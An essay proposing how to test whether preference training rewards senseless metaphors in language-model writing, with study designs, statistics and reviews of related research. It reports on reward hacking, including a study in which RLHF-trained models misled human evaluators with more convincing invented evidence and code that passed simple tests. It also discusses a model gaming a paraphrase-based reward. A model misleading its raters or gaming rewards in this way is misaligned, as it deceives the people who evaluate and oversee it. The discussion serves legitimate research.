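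The commenter's readings raise the question of whether a reader who works at a text finds sense in it or adds sense to it. Davidson thinks the reader always does some of both. He compares metaphors to dreams, whose interpretation tells us about the interpreter as well as the dreamer.

Readers can easily find meaning in a bad metaphor. Black gives "A chair is a syllogism" as an example of a failed metaphor and challenges us to make sense of it. One could say that a seat rests on its legs as a conclusion rests on its premises, and that either falls if a support is unsound. The metaphor is still not a good one, but it now has a meaning. If a metaphor passes whenever a rater can find some meaning in it, almost every metaphor will pass.

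*Relevance theory*, an account of communication by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, offers one way to distinguish reward hacking from a matter of taste. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a listener draws consequences from what a speaker says, starting with the easiest, until the results justify the effort. The speaker is responsible only for the consequences they could expect the listener to reach, and the listener is responsible for any others.

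A language model may not expect anything of its readers, but we can ask instead what most readers of the passage would work out with reasonable effort. They would probably arrive at the self-deceiving courtier, but almost certainly not at the letter of the alphabet.

*LLMs and Literature* argues that the writer's intention matters much less than critics assume. A sunset can move people although nobody intended anything by it, and the post argues that the same is true of a text. If that is right, the meaning that readers supply may be worth having. Rewarding it is still a bad idea, because willing readers can supply a meaning for almost any obscure phrase. Training a model on their approval would not favor words that mean something over words that merely leave room for a meaning.

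### Why should experts decide?

Expert judgment would avoid the problem of readers who admire too easily. In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, Alexander offers a theory of why experts and ordinary readers disagree. He describes bad taste as the overuse of effects that are easy to produce and work very well on inexperienced audiences. Experts have seen these effects so often that they find them irritating. Good taste, in his account, means avoiding them and leaving room for subtler patterns.

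His best examples come from his own toddlers, who love rainbow colours, sparkles, smiling animals and a song called "Choo Choo Train". Their favourite orange juice gets 90% of its calories from sugar. These things are easy to make, and their appeal is obvious. He thinks the same is true of the language-model poems that beat human poets in blind comparisons, since they rely on simple rhymes and the grandeur of nature.

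Yet Alexander doubts that experts should decide what counts as good art. If artists gave up all the easy effects and then the moderately difficult ones, he says, only ten geniuses could produce good work and only ten connoisseurs could enjoy it. Everyone else would live among things they found ugly. He imagines a superintelligence that finds even the most sophisticated human art crude and admires only a seemingly featureless sphere with variations in texture that humans can't perceive. We wouldn't throw out our art on its advice, so he asks why we should do so on the advice of a clever human.

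He thinks the best argument for expert taste is that experts claim to get more pleasure from sophisticated art than other people get from gimmicks. He is sceptical of this too, because experts spend much of their time calling one another's art bad, and his daughter gets more joy from "Choo Choo Train" than he can remember getting from anything.

These doubts weaken the case for treating every departure from expert judgment as reward hacking. General readers and trained writers often prefer different texts, and a model that pleases general readers may be doing what its developer wants. But Alexander's theory is mainly about overuse, which is a different fault from making no sense. A reader may understand the line about dyed and draped emotions and still like it after explaining it, but be sick of the device after seeing it in twenty stories.

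A rater who compares two texts can't report this irritation, because it comes only after reading many texts. If developers want prose that people will still enjoy after months of use, a reward based on single comparisons doesn't measure that, and models can exploit the reward. That would be ordinary reward hacking, even if every metaphor made sense.

### When raters are wrong about facts

Tasks with right answers make it easier to study whether training can teach a model to fool its raters. Wen and colleagues used two such tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. They compared small models, with about seven billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

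The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer about the passages. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a reason to be careful.

| Training reward | Increase in answers that people approved | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF |
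|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers had hardly become more accurate. Before RLHF, the model sometimes supported a wrong answer with invented evidence that was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, the invented evidence was more convincing and the model's arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so people relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. If something similar happens with metaphors, training should remove the obviously senseless ones and keep those that take some effort to recognize as senseless.

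Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then found serious problems in the code. During training on the questions, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. In 86–88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, the remaining text wasn't enough to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. So the language model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

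They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but they can't be the whole reason the original model got worse.

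Chandna and colleagues reran only this one setting and did not use human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check everything either, but the original paper doesn't mention this. Both groups accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

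People did approve more wrong answers from these particular models after RLHF, but the critique makes it much less certain that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. It also makes the comparison with metaphors more useful, because it shows how much a judgment depends on what the judge can check. A reward model without the passage can't tell a true argument from a merely plausible one. A rater who never tries to explain a metaphor is in a similar position, although everything needed to check it is on the page.

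### Preferences that raters withdraw

These arguments suggest that a preference for a metaphor counts as hacked if the rater withdraws it after trying to say what the metaphor means. To test this, the rater chooses between two texts, tries to explain the metaphor in its context, and chooses again. To allow for Davidson's view of metaphor, the explanation can use other metaphors or just say what the phrase made the rater notice.

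This separates reward hacking from emptiness without requiring an expert to overrule anyone. If readers find no meaning in a surrealist line and still want it, the line may be empty, but their preference is a matter of taste. Someone who understands a metaphor but paraphrases it badly can also keep their choice, which answers Hills's objection to Cavell.

The criterion can err in both directions. Raters may talk themselves into a meaning, as with the chair and the syllogism, and keep a preference they would otherwise have dropped. Explanation can also spoil a good metaphor. Hills quotes the poet Marianne Moore, who warned that "expanded explanation tends to spoil the lion's leap". Some raters will therefore withdraw their preference for metaphors that make sense, and researchers would have to subtract that effect.

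The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough measure of how much reward an empty metaphor gets only because raters haven't tried to explain it. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a text with an empty metaphor to a plain one, and that 45 still do after trying to explain the metaphor. The difference in reward falls by 0.6, from about 0.4 to −0.2. If the same exercise with a sensible metaphor reduces the number from 60 to 57, explanation alone lowers the difference by about 0.1. Subtracting this leaves about 0.5 for the empty metaphor.

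## How could the effect be tested directly?

A direct test needs pairs of passages that differ in whether a metaphor makes sense and in as little else as possible. The design proposed below combines methods that psychologists and AI researchers already use for other purposes.

### Changing one word

To make each pair, researchers start with a short passage that ends in a metaphor that makes sense. They then replace the metaphor's vehicle with an equally vivid word that has no relevant similarity to the subject. *Enhancement of visual attention precedes the emergence of novel metaphor interpretations* created new metaphors in a similar way, by replacing the vehicles of familiar ones.

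An example passage is "Each year took a little more from her: first the neighbours' names, then her cousins', then her sons'. Her memory was a coastline." The metaphor's ground is gradual loss from the outside inwards. In the broken version, the last sentence becomes "Her memory was a greenhouse." Both vehicles are two-syllable compound nouns for something easy to picture, but a greenhouse has no obvious connection with losing names in that order.

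One pair isn't enough, because readers may prefer the word "greenhouse" whether or not it makes sense. So a second passage reverses the roles of the two words: "The school was gentle with shy children. They did well there, and badly as soon as they left. The school was a greenhouse." Here "greenhouse" makes sense, because a greenhouse protects plants without preparing them for the weather outside. Replacing it with "coastline" gives the broken version.

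| Passage | Ending in "coastline" | Ending in "greenhouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Her memory | Sound (reward 2.0) | Broken (reward 2.3) |
| The school | Broken (reward 2.0) | Sound (reward 2.9) |

The rewards in the table are invented. Judging by the first passage alone, the reward model seems to score the broken metaphor 0.3 points higher than the sound one. In the second passage, it scores the sound metaphor 0.9 points higher. The average of the two differences, (−0.3 + 0.9) / 2, is 0.3 points in favour of the metaphor that makes sense. The model also scores "greenhouse" 0.6 points higher than the other word regardless of sense, but this cancels out of the average. Differences in the two words' length and frequency also cancel if they matter equally in both passages.

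*Normative Data for Novel Nominal Metaphors, Novel Similes, Literal, and Anomalous Utterances* (Jankowiak, 2020) also kept the last word constant and changed the topic. Its English set has 120 new metaphors such as "Viruses are travellers", each matched with an anomalous sentence such as "Tables are travellers". On a scale from 1 to 7 for meaningfulness, native speakers gave the metaphors an average of 4.50 and the anomalous sentences 1.85. Changing one word can therefore be enough to destroy a sentence's meaning. But no anomalous sentence averaged above 2.52, and few readers would admire "Tables are travellers", so a direct test needs broken metaphors that sound better.

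Separate groups of readers would therefore rate the materials first. One group would rate how novel and surprising each version is, and the researchers would drop pairs whose two versions differ much. Another group would rate how well each version makes sense. *The Role of Literal Features During Processing of Novel Verbal Metaphors* dropped four of its 40 metaphors based on a similar check. The odds of a higher rating were about eight times as great for its metaphors as for incoherent sentences.

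Familiarity is the hardest thing to match because it tends to rise with meaningfulness. The two correlated at .76 among Jankowiak's new English metaphors, and at .85 among the everyday metaphors in Bressler, Mangiaterra and colleagues' *Figurative Archive* (2026), a database of 996 Italian metaphors. If researchers kept only pairs whose two versions felt equally familiar, both versions might make about equally good sense in most of those pairs. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing literary metaphors in whole passages. In the same archive, the correlation was .67 when readers saw literary metaphors alone, but only .08 for the 65 that other readers saw in their original passages.

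A third version ends in a plain sentence, such as "Her memory was getting worse." This version is needed to test the weak claim, which is partly about whether empty metaphors are preferred to plain prose.

### What readers would do

The human part of the study has five steps:

1. Readers choose the better of two versions, at their own speed and without any mention of metaphor or sense.
2. Other readers see the passage, then its last sentence, and decide as fast as they can whether it makes sense.
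3. The readers from the first step write down what the metaphor conveys.
4. Judges who don't know which version a reader saw group the explanations by meaning and mark those that fit the passage.
5. The readers from the first step choose again.

Readers have to make their first choice before they are asked whether the metaphors make sense, because that question could affect their preferences, as it may have done in Littlemore and colleagues' study. For the same reason, different people do the timed task.

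Showing readers two versions side by side that differ in one word also draws attention to that word, and people comparing chatbot answers rarely see such similar pairs. Some readers should therefore compare two longer answers, A and B, that differ in many ways. Half of them would see A with the metaphor that makes sense and half would see it with the broken one, while B stays the same. If A won 58% of the time with the metaphor that makes sense and 56% with the broken one, the difference between the metaphors would hardly affect the result, even if readers noticed it when they saw the sentences together.

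Agreement between explanations has a simple measure, the chance that two randomly chosen readers gave the same meaning. If N readers give meanings that n₁, n₂ and so on of them share, the chance is

agreement = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

Suppose 20 readers explain "Her memory was a coastline". If 14 mention gradual loss, four mention an uneven edge and two mention the sea, agreement is 0.52. If the readers split evenly between four meanings, agreement is 0.21, and if no two agree, it is 0. Ambiguous metaphors also score low, so the researchers should call a metaphor empty only if the judges' marks for fit are low too.

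Researchers already collect most of the data this step needs. Reid, Al-Azary and Katz, in *Metaphors*, asked people to list features of metaphors such as "music is medicine" and of "music" and "medicine" separately. Bressler and colleagues' archive includes the interpretations that 76 students wrote for 124 metaphors. It also includes ratings of how many interpretations each metaphor has and how strong its metaphorical interpretation is. These two ratings correlated at .44, so readers who say that a metaphor has many meanings don't usually seem to mean "it could be anything".

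Agreement can also be misleadingly high because readers may summarize the passage instead of interpreting the metaphor. Someone who reads about the forgotten names will probably say that "Her memory was a greenhouse" means "she was forgetting people". To detect this, another group sees "Her memory was a ____" and says what the missing word probably conveys. If both groups give the same answers, the word "greenhouse" contributed nothing to the explanations.

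A preference counts as hacked if the reader withdraws it in the second choice, after trying to explain the metaphor. People also change their minds just because they choose twice, so a control group should spend the same time on an unrelated task before choosing again.

### Slow evidence or caution?

In the second step, a reader may respond slowly because the sentence is hard to understand or because the reader is being careful. The *drift–diffusion model*, a standard model of quick decisions between two options, can separate these causes by using response times and answers together.

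The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for "makes sense" and one for "doesn't make sense", and the reader answers when it reaches either. The *drift rate*, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because a careful reader waits for more evidence. The model adds a *non-decision time* for reading the words and pressing the key.

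If the total starts halfway and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

P("makes sense") = 1 / (1 + e^(−va)), and mean decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(va / 2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The table applies this to a sound metaphor.

| Reader | v | a | Mean decision time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.60 s | 95% |
| Weaker evidence | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.85 s | 82% |
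| More caution | 1.50 | 2.64 | 0.85 s | 98% |

Weaker evidence and greater caution slow the reader by the same amount, but weaker evidence lowers accuracy while greater caution raises it. In practice, researchers fit the model to the full distribution of response times, which gives them more information than the averages.

Yoon, Shin and Jeon (2021), in *The critical role of interference control in metaphor comprehension*, fitted this model to the answers of 38 Korean speakers. Participants saw a context sentence for 2.5 seconds, then a metaphor, and decided whether the two made sense together. For example, "He is glue" followed either "He arranged many blind dates" or a sentence about a man who drives friends apart. Familiar metaphors had a higher drift rate than new ones, but the effect of context on drift was too small to be reliable.

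Participants were good at rejecting metaphors that the context contradicted. With new metaphors, they were about eight percentage points more accurate at rejecting these than at accepting metaphors that the context supported. This is mild evidence that readers aren't easily fooled, at least when they are asked whether a metaphor makes sense. But a contradicted ground is easier to notice than a missing one, and nothing in the passage about forgotten names contradicts "greenhouse".

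The proposed study would have to change three of Yoon and colleagues' settings:

- They scored answers as correct or incorrect. For broken metaphors it is more useful to score them as "makes sense" or "doesn't", so that the drift rate can be positive or negative. A positive drift for a broken metaphor would mean that readers feel it makes sense.
- They fixed the starting point halfway between the boundaries. A reader who believes that a poet wrote the line may start closer to "makes sense", so the starting point should be free to vary.
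- They kept each person's caution the same in every condition, so their results can't show whether caution changed.

If sound and broken metaphors appear in random order, readers should be equally cautious with both, because they set their level of caution before they know which kind comes next. Researchers can change that level between blocks of trials, for example by warning readers in one block that they will have to explain some of the metaphors.

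This comparison would help answer the open question about hasty raters. If a broken metaphor has a drift of −0.5, raising a from 1 to 3 reduces the share of readers who accept it from 38% to 18%, so more care solves most of the problem. If its drift is +0.5, the same extra care increases acceptance from 62% to 82%, because the evidence readers collect is misleading. In that case, asking raters to slow down would not help, but asking them for a paraphrase might.

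The model works best for decisions that take up to about 1.5 seconds, though researchers have also applied it to slower ones. Participants in Yoon and colleagues' study took about a second, while those in Littlemore and colleagues' study took three or four seconds on highly innovative metaphors. Showing the passage first and timing only the short final sentence should keep most answers under about 1.5 seconds.

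### Measuring reward models

The main measure for a reward model is the difference in reward between the sound and broken versions, averaged over the crossed passages. The researchers should use several reward models, as in the existing counterfactual tests. AI judges should see each pair in both orders.

A reward model might score the version that makes sense higher only because its wording is more probable. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), older language models that fill in missing words gave the highest probability to literal sentences, followed by common metaphors, new metaphors and nonsense. If newer models do the same, a reward for probable wording will look like a reward for sense. The researchers should therefore use a base model to measure how probable each version is, and test whether the difference in reward remains when the two versions are about equally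 probable.

Word associations can mislead in a similar way. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri found that shared words affected models' results on metaphor tasks, and a sound vehicle usually has more in common with the words around it than a broken one does. Bressler and colleagues used the contexts in which words occur to measure how far apart a topic and vehicle are in meaning. Researchers could use the same measure to choose broken vehicles that are as close to the passage as the sound ones. For the passage about memory, "photograph" might be a harder test than "greenhouse" because people associate photographs with memory, but readers would also find it easier to supply a ground for "photograph".

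If a reward model favours broken metaphors, feature analysis may help explain why. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* tried this on a small open reward model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which a person can interpret. The researchers looked for features that affected the reward, then removed them one at a time and measured how the reward changed.

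Some of the features were superficial. The reward model gave lower rewards to answers with web addresses, and it gave a correct answer a much higher reward with "Thank you. No problem!" added. A commenter traced the lower rewards for web addresses to the training data, where 940 pairs had "https://" only in the rejected answer and 199 had it only in the preferred answer. However, removing the features rarely closed the whole gap in reward.

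With the metaphor pairs, researchers would look for features that respond differently to the two versions. If removing a feature for lofty abstract language eliminated the difference in reward, they could conclude that the reward model was responding to style. The post also warns that it is hard to change one property of a text without changing others. For instance, shortening an answer may also remove its final full stop. The crossed passages reduce this problem because the same words appear in both conditions.

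### Measuring a trained model

The final measure is the share of a model's metaphors that are empty, before and after preference training. The researchers need versions of the model saved immediately before and after that stage, so that they don't attribute the effects of supervised fine-tuning to preference training. Both versions answer the same prompts, and readers try to explain the metaphors without knowing which version wrote them.

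To detect a rise from 10% to 15% with 80% probability, the researchers would need about 690 sentences from each version. If 20 people explained every sentence, that would come to more than 27,000 explanations. The researchers could reduce this number by first using a quick sense judgment to set aside the obviously sensible sentences, but they would also set aside the empty ones that seem sensible, which are the ones they want to find. So they should also collect explanations for a random sample of the sentences they set aside.

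Comparing versions of a model from before and after preference training shows that a change happened during the training, but not which preferences caused it. To find out, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on readers' first choices and the other on the choices they made after explaining the metaphors. If the first copy wrote more empty metaphors, the difference would come from what readers reward before they try to explain a metaphor.

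The claims predict different patterns across these measures. "No effect" means that raters and reward models penalise senseless metaphors enough to stop them from spreading.

| Measure | Weak claim | Strong claim | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound against broken (choices or reward) | Sound slightly ahead, or a tie | Broken ahead | Sound well ahead |
| Broken against plain (choices or reward) | Broken ahead | Broken ahead | Plain ahead |
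| Empty metaphors as a share of all sentences, after training | Rises | Rises | Does not rise |
| Empty metaphors as a share of striking ones, after training | Need not rise | Rises | Does not rise |

A tie between sound metaphors and broken ones would still support the weak claim if the broken ones also beat plain prose.

### How many pairs?

Suppose that 60% of readers really prefer one kind of metaphor to the other. The researchers want an 80% chance of telling this from an even split, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent choices they need is

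n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Detecting a smaller preference takes far more choices. A 55% preference takes about 780, and the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward found for overused words would take about 3,400.

The figure of 194 assumes that every choice involves a new pair and a new reader. In practice, several readers judge each pair and each reader judges several pairs, so the choices are not independent. If one broken metaphor happens to sound lovely, all its readers will tend to choose it. The researchers have to multiply 194 by roughly

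1 + (readers per pair − 1) × ρ₁ + (pairs per reader − 1) × ρ₂,

where ρ₁ is the correlation between choices about the same pair and ρ₂ is the correlation between choices by the same reader. If 20 readers judge each pair, each reader judges ten pairs, and the correlations are 0.1 and 0.05, the multiplier is 3.35. The study then needs about 650 choices, which 68 readers and 34 pairs would provide.

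Extra readers can't make up for too few pairs. With ρ₁ at 0.1, ten pairs provide no more information than 100 independent choices, however many people judge the pairs. The analysis also has to account for differences between readers and between items, as the statistical models in Pissani and de Almeida's *Metaphors in context and in isolation* (2026) did.

### Contexts that rescue nonsense

A passage can easily give a broken metaphor a meaning that the researchers didn't intend, as Olsen and Padó (2026) showed in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*. They took 200 strange sentences from five datasets, including one that other researchers had made by altering published metaphors ("The date was a bus"). Two small language models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote contexts in which the sentences might make sense. People then rated each sentence from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes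 sense"), first alone and then in context.

The average rating rose from about 3.9 to about 5.3 with Phi's contexts and 5.4 with Llama's. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 when they saw it alone. Its rating rose to 6 after Llama described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run.

Olsen and Padó report that the share of "purely nonsensical" sentences fell from 45.5% to 24.5%. These percentages probably count any sentence that at least one rater gave a 1, because only 56 of the roughly 800 ratings in context were 1s. Raters agreed only slightly (rank correlation of .16), so two raters are too few to decide whether a particular sentence is nonsense.

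In some contexts, the models made sense of a sentence by inventing a meaning. For "The student was a shooting sail", one model explained that a shooting sail is raised quickly to catch the wind, and that the student learned just as quickly. Olsen and Padó found no trace online of many of the special usages that the models presented as fact. Readers of the proposed passages won't be given such explanations, but a determined reader could still make sense of a metaphor by saying that her memories were dying one by one like neglected plants. The sense ratings and paraphrases should show how many readers do this, and the researchers should replace any vehicle that many readers make sense of in this way.

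AI judges could read sense into nonsensical metaphors even more often. When Phi rated sentences in contexts it had written, its scores hardly depended on how sensible it had rated the same sentences on their own. The researchers should therefore record a judge's score before asking for an explanation.

Context doesn't always raise ratings. In Olsen and Padó's data, it slightly lowered the ratings of sentences that already made complete sense, perhaps because readers had more to keep in mind. Pissani and de Almeida found that putting 300 two-word metaphors, such as "broken heart", in sentences made them seem very slightly more familiar but had no reliable effect on how apt they seemed. If the passages raise the ratings of broken metaphors and lower those of sound ones, the difference between them will be smaller than when sentences are rated alone, and the study will need more pairs to detect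 it.

Authorship labels are easier to control. Haverals and Martin found that these labels affect judgments, so readers and AI judges should be told either nothing about who wrote the passages or the same thing about both versions.

If the test uses well-known metaphors, a reward model may score "Juliet is the harp" below "Juliet is the sun" simply because the original appeared thousands of times in its training data. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, point out that it is very hard to create good metaphors that have never appeared online, and that the ones psychologists write for experiments tend not to be apt. A weak "sound" metaphor would make the broken version look good by comparison. The best solution is probably to pay writers for new passages and keep the passages offline until the tests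 are over. Once they are public, later models may learn to recognise them, as Heilig suspected had happened with his phrases.

### Why not train on these measures?

If the tests worked, developers might be tempted to use them as rewards. Speed would be the most convenient measure to reward, since an empty metaphor should take longer to understand than a good one, but rewarding it would also favor clichés over new metaphors that make sense. In Yoon and colleagues' study, participants took 954 milliseconds to judge familiar metaphors and 1,088 to judge new ones, although both kinds made sense.

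Even a small reward for speed could have a large effect. Suppose a developer gives one point for each second saved, and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1. The familiar metaphor saves 0.134 seconds compared with the new one, so training would multiply the ratio of its probability to the new one's by e^(0.134/0.1), or about 3.8. The model would write fewer fresh metaphors as well as fewer empty ones.

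Ratings of interpretability have the same bias. In *Making the Unseen Seen*, readers found conventional metaphors about as interpretable as literal sentences, and new metaphors almost a standard deviation less interpretable. Scoring metaphors by how closely paraphrases of them agree would also favour "That lawyer is a shark", which nearly everyone explains the same way, over a line with several good readings.

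A reward for metaphors that are read quickly would discourage the effort that poetic metaphors may depend on. Utsumi (2003), in *How Are Poetic Effects Evoked by Metaphor?*, proposes that a metaphor has a poetic effect when its topic and vehicle seem not to fit, the reader works hard to connect them, and that effort produces a rich interpretation. Under this reward, such a metaphor would score as badly as a meaningless one that takes just as long to read.

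Readers' second choices would make a better reward, because a reader can stick with a difficult line that was worth the effort. A model could still exploit them by explaining its own metaphors, as in "Her memory was a coastline, worn away a little at a time from the outside in." Readers could easily paraphrase that sentence, though many would prefer it without the explanation. It would be safer to keep these measures out of training and use them to check the finished model on passages it has never seen.
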